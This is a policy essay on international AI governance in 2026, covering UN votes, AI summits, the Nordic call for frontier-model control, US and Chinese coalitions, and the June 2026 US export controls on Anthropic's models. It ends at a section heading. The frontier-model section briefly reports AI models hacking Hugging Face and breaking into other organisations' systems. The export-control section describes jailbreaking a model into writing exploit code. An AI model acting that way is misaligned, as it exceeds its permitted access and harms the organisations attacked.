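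The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, as EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports. (Kommersant gives 42 abstentions.) The United States said the text favoured particular technologies. The EU called it an attempt to influence another UN process before the real discussions had begun, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected mainly to the procedure. Cuba defended the draft, saying developing countries needed a meaningful part in setting the rules.

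The majority was small for a draft about bringing countries together. At least 55 of the G77's members did not vote for it. Zambia, one of the countries the draft was supposed to help, abstained because nobody had secured funding for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next Dialogue. The dispute was also partly about Russia and timing, so a text from Kenya or Brazil might have won more support. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

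A majority can achieve more when its members control something the rule affects. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke compares the AI process with the effort to write a UN convention on international tax cooperation, which developing countries favour because they consider the OECD's rules unfair. Those countries can tax what a foreign company does on their own territory, but they have no authority over how a company trains a model in the United States.

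Countries outside the major AI powers could agree among themselves on which AI systems they will buy, how they will report accidents and which uses they will ban. An agreement on these matters among 100 willing states might do more good than a vague text from all 193 UN members, although the coalition could not claim, as the UN does, to speak for everyone. Consensus is most valuable where one country outside the agreement can defeat a rule's purpose, as with the most dangerous uses of biology.

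### Has the UN changed what AI developers do?

The UN process influences AI developers if it changes how they train, test, release or monitor their models. For example, a company might start testing its chatbot in Hausa because of the panel's findings on African languages. The influence could also be indirect, for instance if Kenya's regulator copied a UN definition of an AI incident into law and foreign companies had to use that definition when reporting incidents. Guterres's common baselines and verification methods would be much more ambitious, because they would apply to frontier systems everywhere.

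So far, nobody has shown a change of this kind. Accounts of the Compact, the panel and the Geneva meeting describe who took part, what problems they identified and which priorities they shared. The evidence is lacking partly because the panel presented its first report only in July. A change would also be hard to attribute to the UN, because a company that improves its safety tests in Hausa, for example, may do so to win Nigerian customers.

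Some governments now meet developers more directly through another UN body, the ITU, which launched the AI for Good Global Commission in July. The commission has about 44 members. Tanner and colleagues list leaders from Rwanda, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo alongside executives from NVIDIA, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. A president could use the commission to ask an executive why a model fails in their country's languages. But the commission gives priority to the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, an issue that has little to do with how companies test frontier models. It also gives companies a chance to influence presidents.

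Developing countries have had clearer success in influencing governments' agendas. In the September 2026 General Assembly debate, more delegations spoke about AI than about climate change or human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). Such attention may eventually lead to laws and contracts that bind companies. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues report doubted that results would come quickly, and they did not expect the Assembly to achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models.

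### New York and the 2027 review

The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. Their task is harder than that of the first co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, who could describe where views seemed to be converging without needing governments' consent. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the new co-chairs must also hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance.

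Because the United States issues the visas, the location gives it some practical power over a process it has criticised. Palestinian President Mahmoud Abbas could not travel to New York for the General Assembly in 2025 or 2026. For most poor countries, money is probably the bigger obstacle, as Zambia's abstention suggests.

The common understandings will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact. The Center on International Cooperation expects the review in September 2027, although Oweke had expected it between October 2027 and August 2028. Governments disagree about how much the UN should do on AI, and they can settle this at the review. Oweke thinks they could give the Dialogue a negotiated outcome or start work on an international legal instrument. They could also decide that the new institutions are ineffective and end the UN's mandate on AI.

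Much may depend on the scope of the UN's review of its Global Digital Compact. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, contrasts a narrow review, which would check progress on what the Compact itself sets out, with a wide one, in which all countries could also assess the arrangements that have grown up around it, such as China's World AI Cooperation Organization and Pax Silica. Schoemaker prefers the wide review because those groups choose their own members, and excluded countries have nowhere else to question them. The President of the General Assembly will appoint the review's co-facilitators, who will have considerable influence over its scope.

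Schoemaker works for the United Nations University and so has some interest in a larger role for the UN, but the argument about excluded countries is sound. A country like Malawi has little to offer Pax Silica in return for membership. In the Assembly it can at least ask how the group's decisions will affect its access to chips, though it could not make the group change those decisions. A wide review would also give the major AI powers more to object to, and could turn a discussion of the Compact into a dispute about their rival organisations.

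A narrow review might have a better chance of preserving the Dialogue, which has some value for countries with few other seats in international AI talks. If governments can't agree to extend the Dialogue beyond the New York session, the panel will keep producing evidence until February 2029 without the forum meant to discuss it.

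## Influence through summits, coalitions and bargaining

Governments that don't want to wait for 193 UN members to agree can try to shape AI governance in smaller groups. They can host a summit, sign an appeal with other leaders, mediate between the United States and China, or bargain with them over trade. Most of these options require money, technology or a useful location, not just a vote, so they suit India or Singapore better than Malawi.

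### Hosting a summit

A summit's host chooses the theme, invites the guests and usually writes the first draft of the final statement. Other governments can ask for changes, but they start from the host's text. Hosts in the AI summit series have had particular freedom because the series has no fixed membership or agenda.

The United Kingdom used the first summit, in 2023, to draw attention to extreme risks. The Bletchley Declaration warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks from their models. France shifted the focus to investment and adoption at the 2025 summit. India called its February 2026 meeting in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit and focused it on sharing AI's benefits.

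The summit's declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) has seven themes, including access to AI resources, skills, science and energy efficiency. Like the G77, it treats digital infrastructure and affordable connectivity as prerequisites for using AI. Most themes come with a document or platform, such as a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI and a collection of successful AI applications that other countries can copy. The documents and platforms are voluntary, and in most cases the governments only "take note" of them.

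The declaration addresses safety mainly under the theme "Secure and Trusted AI". It recognises the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation, and welcomes a shared collection of technical tools and benchmarks. It does not mention catastrophic harm, testing before release or loss of control.

Ninety countries, the EU and a UN agency for agricultural development endorsed the declaration. The countries included the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Israel and Iran. India kept collecting endorsements after the summit. The total rose from 88 on 21 February to 91 three days later, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), and later reached 92.

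Only 12 of the 54 African states endorsed the declaration of a summit that was meant to serve the Global South, and Nigeria and South Africa were not among them. That is still more than in 2024, when UN advisers counted six African states that had endorsed at least one of seven earlier initiatives.

The governments seem to have settled the wording before they met. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a revised draft, dated 10 February, that is almost identical to the final text. The United States had refused to sign the Paris summit's statement a year earlier, so its endorsement of this declaration was an achievement for Indian diplomacy. But Washington gave up very little by endorsing it, because the text favours voluntary measures and imposes no obligations.

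India was the clearest beneficiary. EnterpriseAM reported $250 billion in investment pledges for AI infrastructure in India and another $20 billion for advanced technology companies, though summit pledges aren't always fulfilled. Frontier AI companies also made voluntary commitments, including one to help produce evidence on how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. Labour ministries could use that evidence, but it has little to do with how companies test dangerous capabilities.

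South Africa had a harder time as host of the G20 in 2025. It wanted the group to address structural inequality, including in AI, and it set up a high-level task force on AI and data. Gillwald (2026), in *From Davos to New Delhi, Rupture of Global Order Tests AI Governance*, describes how the task force ended with a weak chair's statement, which commits only the chair, instead of a ministerial declaration. Gillwald blames rich democracies and international agencies as well as the United States. The United States boycotted South Africa's meetings and then excluded the country from the 2026 G20 in Florida, and other middle powers did little in response.

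India and South Africa both set agendas as hosts, but South Africa asked its guests for changes that would have required concessions. A host can therefore change what governments discuss more easily than what they agree to do. Influence over the topics still matters for safety, because the AI summits largely stopped producing statements about the most dangerous models between Bletchley and New Delhi.

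### Joint appeals

Governments that wanted to revisit the subject in 2026 did so outside the summit series. On 21 September, two days before the UN Security Council met on frontier AI, Norway and Finland led a group of governments in issuing *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. An appeal like this has no legal force, but it can show hesitant governments that they would not be alone in supporting a rule, and it gives diplomats agreed wording for later negotiations.

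The call makes three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
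3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability.

The second demand is for the specific capacity a country needs to judge a model, so it links safety to capacity-building more closely than the G77's statements did. The call also says that stronger oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, which partly addresses Pakistan's fear that safety will become a form of gatekeeping.

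There were 22 signatories at launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission. (Finland's president and prime minister both signed.)

| Region | Countries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Netherlands, Norway, Spain | 11 |
| Middle East and Türkiye | Bahrain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | 3 |
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, Kazakhstan, Singapore | 3 |
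| Africa | Kenya, South Africa | 2 |
| North America | Canada | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | None | 0 |

More than half the countries that signed are European, and none is in South Asia or among the world's poorest. The United States and China did not sign. The United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by the following day, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Stanciuc counted 21 countries by then, so one more could have joined, or Finland could have been counted twice. The call remains open to other leaders.

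The signatories also include Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, all members of the G77, whose joint statements never asked for mandatory testing. South Africa's signature is especially informative because its foreign minister took no clear position on binding rules at the General Assembly that week, yet President Cyril Ramaphosa signed a demand for mandatory tests.

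The signatories cannot meet the first demand by themselves. Companies can choose to test their models, but only a government with authority over the companies can require testing, and most frontier developers are in the two countries that stayed away. The European Commission comes closest to that authority because the EU can set conditions for selling in its market.

France, which had not signed in September, gathered governments and companies in Paris seven weeks later. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes the statement they issued on 9 November as a commitment to AI that is safe, secure and widely available. The governments included Canada (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*) and Finland. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral also signed and promised to have mechanisms for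 shutting down their systems, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The participants pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*).

The Paris declaration added promises from the companies to what had been a demand by governments. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. Some testing was already under way. Tanner and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI had made agreements with the US government's AI testing centre in 2024, and that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to evaluations before release. So a test that OpenAI runs in December would be weak evidence that the declaration changed the company's behaviour.

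If a company warned the Canadian or Kenyan government after an accident in California, that would be better evidence, because foreign governments have had no general right to such a warning. Even then, under the declaration, they would still depend on the company's willingness to send one. Barbados's prime minister has gone further and asked that buyers have the power to cut off a model.

### Brokerage between the United States and China

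*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that middle powers can gain influence because AI is so hard to understand that the major AI powers need their help. Even someone with full access to a model's weights may not be able to explain a particular answer. Governments therefore rely on audits, certificates and documented procedures, which gives influence to whoever runs them. The United States and China also have no credible way to verify each other's capabilities or promises. Tran thinks "technological swing states", which have technical skills and close ties to both powers, can mediate between them and certify claims that neither would believe from the other.

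The paper describes three mechanisms and illustrates each with one country.

South Korea's strategy is to delay and hedge. A state that postpones commitments it can't easily reverse gives both the United States and China a reason to keep courting it. Tran cites a projection that South Korean companies would make more than 60% of the world's memory chips in 2025. In 2024, more than half of the country's chip exports went to China. When the United States restricted sales of chip-making equipment to China in 2022, Seoul won waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep equipping their Chinese factories.

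That was a success, but South Korea was protecting its own companies. It did not certify anything or carry messages between Washington and Beijing. Its leverage came from memory chips and would have been just as strong even if AI models were easy to understand. The gains were also fragile. By mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might withdraw the waivers, and South Korea's favoured status under the AI Diffusion Rule lost its value when Washington abandoned the rule. In December 2025 South Korea became a founding signatory of the American-led Pax Silica, which does not look like a delaying tactic.

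Singapore practises what Tran calls selective alignment, working with different partners on different tasks. Its Model AI Governance Framework, first published in 2019, helps companies deal with several sets of international principles and standards at once. Singapore is a founding signatory of Pax Silica, but it has also chosen a Chinese open-weight model over an American one. In April 2025 it hosted researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere who agreed on priorities for AI safety research. That meeting is the closest any of the three countries has come to mediation. But Tran gives no example of the United States or China accepting a Singaporean audit as proof about the other's models.

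The third mechanism, normative intermediation, means changing what other governments think AI rules are for. India did this as host of the G20 in 2023, when it shifted discussion from precaution and security towards development and inclusion. Tran, writing before the New Delhi summit, expected it to strengthen India's role as a broker. Both major powers endorsed India's framing there, but they could do so without giving anything up, and the declaration did not help either of them check what the other was building. *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that India joined Pax Silica in New Delhi on 20 February, the day after the declaration's date.

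The theory describes the three countries' diplomacy fairly well, since they have found ways to work with both powers, but its claim about verification has much less support. An inspector from Singapore would need access to laboratories and perhaps to model weights, which Chatham House's analysts think China cannot accept. Beijing might worry less about a small country's inspectors than about American ones. But in November 2026 India, Singapore and South Korea joined the United States in signing the San Francisco Declaration, which has ten signatories and aims to stop the unauthorised transfer of sensitive AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). China could therefore reasonably doubt their neutrality.

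Washington and Beijing have also managed without a broker so far, agreeing on their AI incident channel directly at the September summit. If the talks stall over how to check compliance, a third country's laboratory may become more attractive. Tran is careful not to overstate the paper's findings, since it covers only three states and does not offer a complete causal theory or assume that these states planned their influence in advance.

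### Bargaining between suppliers

More countries can bargain with the major AI powers than can broker between them, because a country doesn't have to be neutral to sell minerals or buy chips. If the United States and China both want a country's cooperation, it can ask each for a better offer. Their rival groups, Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization, give some idea of what the two powers might offer.

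Pax Silica's seven original signatories were Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) by ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, has emphasised practical projects. In Prokerala's *AI security* (2026), he mentions a $50 million aid package for an AI logistics platform in Panama, a manufacturing curriculum developed with Stanford University, and an economic security zone in the Philippines.

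The Chinese-led organisation promises to help the Global South develop, use and govern AI. According to the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026), the organisation will respect national sovereignty and be open to all countries. Brazil, Russia and South Africa were among its founders, as reported in *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, an opinion article from the South African Institute of International Affairs.

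| | Pax Silica | World AI Cooperation Organization |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | China |
| Form | Non-binding declaration, with separate optional statements | International organisation based in Shanghai |
| Signatories | 25 (August 2026) | 29 (July 2026) |
| Some members | Argentina, Australia, Germany, India, Japan, Kazakhstan, Norway, Panama | Brazil, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia, South Africa |
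| Who can join | Countries the group accepts | Any country |
| Main offer | Investment and a place in American-led supply chains | Help with building and governing AI |
| Specific projects | Logistics platform in Panama; manufacturing curriculum; zone in the Philippines | None announced at the signing |

Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which experts were unimpressed by both Pax Silica and the Chinese-led organisation. The experts asked what Pax Silica could offer without a public plan, and thought its funding was small for its ambitions. The first US funding notice planned for only three agreements, worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The experts saw the Chinese-led organisation, which has few African members, as more of a public relations exercise than a set of commitments. They thought China had helped other countries mainly by releasing open-weight models, which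 governments can download without joining any group.

Membership may still be useful as insurance. Many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models. A government that joins the Shanghai organisation may hope for early access to Chinese equipment or finance, though the founding statement contains no promise of either.

#### Kazakhstan joins both

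Kazakhstan has gone furthest in keeping its options open. It joined Pax Silica at the Washington summit in late June 2026. Three weeks later President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev attended the Shanghai conference where Kazakhstan signed up to the Chinese-led organisation. In September he signed the Finnish-Norwegian call for mandatory testing and a possible international institution, a few days before the United States told the Security Council that it opposed global governance of AI.

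Kazakhstan could join both groups because neither asked for much. Its gains are less clear, because neither group has announced a large project there, and both powers would be interested in Kazakhstan's minerals and its position between Russia and China anyway.

Joining both groups may become harder if they start to demand more. Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration commits its signatories to treat the protection of critical technology supply chains as a shared task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Neither Kazakhstan nor any EU member was among the ten signatories. Washington will be reluctant to share its most sensitive technology with a government it suspects of passing it to Beijing, so Pax Silica could develop an inner circle that excludes countries belonging to both groups.

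#### Minerals, sites and markets

A country's bargaining power depends on having something a supplier can't easily find elsewhere. GovConExec reported that when Norway joined Pax Silica, Helberg pointed to its critical minerals and its sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world. Panama can offer ports and a canal. The Philippines can offer minerals and a location near China, but the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the "Pax" in Pax Silica and Manila's Opportunity* suggests that joining could also alter the region's security arrangements. Manila may therefore be bargaining over its defence as well as its economy.

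Owning a scarce asset doesn't guarantee influence. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing machines, yet the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe bargains weakly because it has no coherent industrial policy for semiconductors. An asset gives its owner more bargaining power when the owner can credibly threaten to withhold it, which is difficult if neighbouring governments want different things in return.

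Plentiful electricity makes a country a valuable location for data centres. Gulf states can offer both power and capital, and a very large American-backed site was already under construction in Abu Dhabi in late 2025. Kenya, which has less to offer, suspended a billion-dollar data centre in May 2026 because it would have used a third of the country's generating capacity. The decision shows that a lower-income country can refuse a large foreign investor, but may also have to turn down investment it wants.

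A large market is the most durable bargaining asset, because companies can replace a source of minerals more easily than a market of 1.4 billion people. India's investment pledges reflect this. Smaller countries could gain some of the same advantage by buying together. SAIIA recommends this for the BRICS group of emerging economies, and considers joint bargaining more realistic for them than a common rulebook because their regulations differ so much.

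Bargaining can also weaken safety rules. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that the United States and 34 other countries signed a separate Pax Silica statement on AI in June 2026, committing to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. A government may accept this commitment to get American investment. The Shanghai chair's statement covers safety in more detail. In it, the chair asks leading companies to proceed with "prudence" and keep AI under human control, but sets no tests that companies must pass.

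### Do dependent countries have a real choice?

These cases are relevant to the second premise of the argument for earning trust, which is that states outside the major AI powers have real choices about foreign safety rules. If those states have no real choices, their opinion of the regulator hardly matters.

SAIIA argues that the choice is mostly an illusion. By its figures, the United States and China host about 86% of the world's data-centre capacity and Africa about 1%. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control close to two thirds of the cloud market. Countries can pass data protection laws and publish AI strategies, but SAIIA calls their sovereignty "rented" because the owners of the machines set prices, decide what may run on them and can switch off access.

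Open-weight models only partly reduce a country's dependence on foreign powers. Malaysia built its national AI programme on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Washington cannot switch off a model that Malaysians have already downloaded. But the model still needs chips, which are mostly American designs, and SAIIA notes that Chinese companies have begun to hold back their best systems. Locally owned infrastructure can also depend on foreign companies. Cassava Technologies, an African company, runs an AI data centre on chips from NVIDIA, which also owns shares in Cassava.

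A lack of expertise also limits governments' choices. In April 2026 South Africa's government withdrew its draft AI policy after people discovered that at least six of its 67 academic references did not exist. Officials had used generative AI to write the draft and had not checked the result. Much of the substance was sound, including a proposed insurance fund for harm caused by AI. A government that struggles to write its own rules may copy foreign ones, whether or not it trusts the regulator behind them.

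The critics are right about hardware, but a country can depend on a supplier without obeying it. Australia, Germany, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Norway and Singapore all joined Pax Silica, which the United States wants, and signed the September call for an international institution, which it opposes. None of these governments could train a leading model without American chips, yet they publicly disagreed with Washington on how to govern AI. Signing an appeal is easy, so this doesn't prove that they would resist real pressure, but it does show that buying American technology has not decided their position on safety.

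#### Sovereign AI

Many governments are trying to widen their choices through "sovereign AI", which means gaining enough control over AI to develop or use it in their national interest. Canada is investing heavily in its own computing infrastructure, and Gillwald notes that it has also made a trade deal with China. South Korea has announced a 100-trillion-won fund as part of a strategy to develop domestic models with companies such as LG and Naver.

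*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a research paper from Chatham House, recommends four approaches. A country can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with the US or China, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several places. The Netherlands specialises in chip-making machines, while Singapore hedges by combining American partnerships with Chinese models.

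The paper accepts that dependence on American and Chinese technology is unavoidable. It argues for control over how a country uses AI, which is much more achievable than control over everything needed to make it. This may be enough to enforce a safety rule. A health ministry that can switch between two chatbots can insist on its own tests, because a supplier that refuses may lose the contract. But if every available model has the same flaw, switching won't help.

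#### Building a frontier model together

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey make a more ambitious proposal in *Access is Not Safety*, that medium-sized economies pool their resources to build frontier models. They wrote after a US order in June 2026 had cut foreign users off from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks. Those users included European organisations that had just begun using it to find flaws in critical software.

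Supporters of a multinational AI partnership argue that, without one, a country like Sweden must either rely on foreign models and risk losing access to them, or limit its use of AI and fall behind. A partnership would guarantee its members access to the models they built. Sweden could contribute low-carbon electricity and skilled researchers, while other members supplied computing power or specialised data.

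The argument for a partnership rests on influence over how AI is developed, as well as access to it. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which its models had reached the internet and broken into other organisations' systems. A customer with a reliable subscription still can't prevent such accidents. To do that, it would need a say in how developers train and test their models, and a partnership would give its members that say over their own models.

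Until recently, a group of countries that wanted to train a frontier model together would have had to put an enormous number of chips in one place, with more electricity than any single European site could supply. Distributed training makes such a project more plausible, because it lets data centres in different countries work on the same model. But nobody has yet demonstrated the newer techniques at the scale of the largest frontier models, and they don't give the countries any more chips. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey estimate that Europe has about a tenth of the working AI compute of the United States, and expect a large gap to remain through 2030.

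The partnership would still have to buy most of its chips from American designers, so the US government could slow it down. Members would also have to agree on who may use the model and who decides when it is too dangerous to release. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that a partnership would not automatically favour safety. If its members felt they were falling behind, they could cut corners as private laboratories do, and the partnership would add another competitor at the frontier.

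Countries outside the partnership might gain a third supplier, which would improve their bargaining position but not give them much control. For Malawi, a model run by Sweden, Canada and Japan would still be foreign, and its safety would depend on regulators whom Malawians did not choose.

#### Which choices are real

How much choice a country has depends on what a safety rule requires of it. Even without chips or engineers, almost any government can decline to sign a rule, pass a weaker version or leave it unenforced. For example, if a rule requires police to investigate people who remove a model's safeguards, a government with no data centres can undermine it by giving the police other priorities. For rules like this, the second premise is well supported, and dependence doesn't weaken it much.

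A supplier has more power when it can attach a rule to something a country needs. The United States can refuse to ship chips to a data centre that won't report how it uses them, and few buyers can get hardware of the same quality elsewhere. Such a buyer may comply even if it doesn't trust American officials, though it can still report as little as possible.

Countries can realistically switch suppliers for many uses of AI, since open-weight models can do a lot of ordinary work in schools and offices. Switching is much less realistic for a government that needs the strongest model to defend its banks against cyberattacks. Unless they can tie rules to access to a large market, as the EU can, countries outside the major AI powers have almost no say in how companies train the most capable models, and many of the most serious risks begin in training.

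## Safety measure or means of control: how motives are judged

Governments judge a foreign safety rule partly by the motive behind it. That motive is hard to determine because the same rule can both reduce a risk and protect an advantage. If the United States required a licence to export its best models, that could keep them from a criminal group and also from a foreign competitor. The officials responsible might want both results, or disagree about which mattered more.

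Other countries cannot tell from a rule's effects whether it is meant for safety or control. Almost any restriction a leading country adopts will protect its lead to some extent, because that country already has the technology. Nor can they tell from a government's refusal to publish its evidence. A government that has learned how an AI model could break into hospital computers should not publish the method, but a government with no such evidence can also say that its evidence is secret.

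Other countries can still look at how a regulator behaves. Five questions help to tell a safety measure from a means of control:

- Does the regulator bear the rule's costs? A government gives something up when it restricts its own companies and users, and much less when only foreigners pay.
- Does the rule apply equally to equally dangerous systems, whoever builds or uses them?
- Did the regulator consult the people and governments that the rule affects?
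- Can outsiders check the reasons? The public may not need the dangerous details if independent experts can see them.
- Does access return once someone has dealt with the risk? A restriction that outlasts its reason probably has another purpose.

No single answer proves a motive. Even an honest regulator may have no time to consult anyone in an emergency, and a long consultation can be held with no intention of using the results. The question about costs is probably the most informative, because a regulator that mainly wants an advantage is unlikely to accept large losses just to look sincere.

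### The order of 12 June 2026

The American company Anthropic released two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted organisations for finding and repairing software flaws.

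Three days later, the US Commerce Department placed both models under export controls. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence to supply them to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

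| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February and March | President Trump tells federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models; the Pentagon labels the company a "supply chain risk" |
| 2 June | Trump signs an executive order on voluntary testing of frontier models, without mandatory licensing |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls; Anthropic shuts off both models |
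| 16–17 June | G7 leaders discuss access for "trusted partners" |
| 26 June | The government allows a group of about 100 US organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The government's stated concern was jailbreaking, which means getting around a model's safeguards with carefully chosen prompts. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Officials feared that hostile users could do the same on a larger scale. One official told Axios that the technology had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its defences.

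Anthropic thought the finding was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company later reported that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including its own older models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The administration gave a much more alarming account in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities.

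Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in its version of events, but it had some outside support. In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy reports that nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote in an open letter that the company's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". They also warned that the order took useful tools away from people who defend computer systems. More than 170 people had signed the letter by the following week.

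By the time the government lifted the controls after 18 days, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them, and computing power for research.

### Reactions from allies and developing countries

The order came just before the G7 summit in Evian, France. The policy researcher Andrea Renda told Fortune (2026) that the six other members were "quite annoyed and upset" about unequal access. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that the United Kingdom asked for an exemption and did not get one. The British politician Al Carns complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that UK hospitals had been piloting.

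President Emmanuel Macron of France said Europeans wouldn't buy models that someone could switch off overnight, but he also wanted access to Anthropic's models restored. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) describes his talks with other leaders and technology executives about supplying the models through trusted partners. In *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026), diplomats said these partners could be countries or companies. Such a scheme would have helped a few close allies without changing most countries' access.

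India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said all democratic countries should have models that can protect their critical infrastructure, and that AI's benefits must reach the Global South, according to the Indian government's record of his remarks (PMINDIA (2026)). India is Anthropic's second-largest market. After the shutdown, people there proposed an annual fund of 500 billion rupees, about $5 billion, for domestic AI, and some called for using Chinese models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*.

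Yasmine Abdillahi, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, writes that African governments learned about the order from the news. Few institutions anywhere had come to depend on models that were only days old. Abdillahi is more worried about the precedent, and compares the order to American controls on encryption in the 1990s, when the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and American companies sold weakened versions of their security products abroad. The EU negotiated relief for its members first, and African countries benefited later from a settlement they had not shaped. Abdillahi argues that foreigners could again get a weaker product than Americans if Washington made controls on AI models permanent.

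### Judging the order by its conduct

The evidence is mixed on whether officials were willing to restrict Americans as well as foreigners. As written, the order restricted only foreigners. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that Americans lost access too, including the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service. But that happened because Anthropic couldn't check nationality, so it is little evidence of what officials had been willing to give up. Their earlier request is better evidence. A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that officials had first asked the company to take Fable 5 down altogether, within 90 minutes, which would have affected American users as much as foreign ones.

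The order did badly on equal treatment. It put a British hospital in the same position as a hostile intelligence service, while an American criminal was still legally free to use Fable 5. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* identifies this failure to distinguish allies from adversaries as the order's main significance. The government also did not restrict OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although Anthropic's tests suggested that model could find the same flaws. The government treated the two companies more equally two weeks later, when OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at its request (Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*), although Anthropic had received an order rather than a request.

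Officials talked to Anthropic before acting, but the two sides disagree about how those talks went. A White House official described hours of "begging", while people close to the company said it had never refused to fix a problem. Allies seem to have had much less warning. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, accuses the administration of blindsiding them. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, but British users were not exempt from the embargo.

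Foreign governments could not easily check the reasons. The letter to Anthropic had no technical details, so outsiders had to compare press leaks with the company's blog posts. A US government testing centre examined the safeguards before and after the company improved them and found them extraordinarily strong, but the public learned of that assessment through Anthropic.

The way access was restored makes the order look much more like a safety measure. The government lifted it soon after Anthropic fixed the reported problem, and Fable 5 came back for foreigners and Americans on the same day. Americans were still favoured with Mythos 5, which US organisations got back first while Anthropic's international partners waited.

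### Security, advantage or a domestic quarrel

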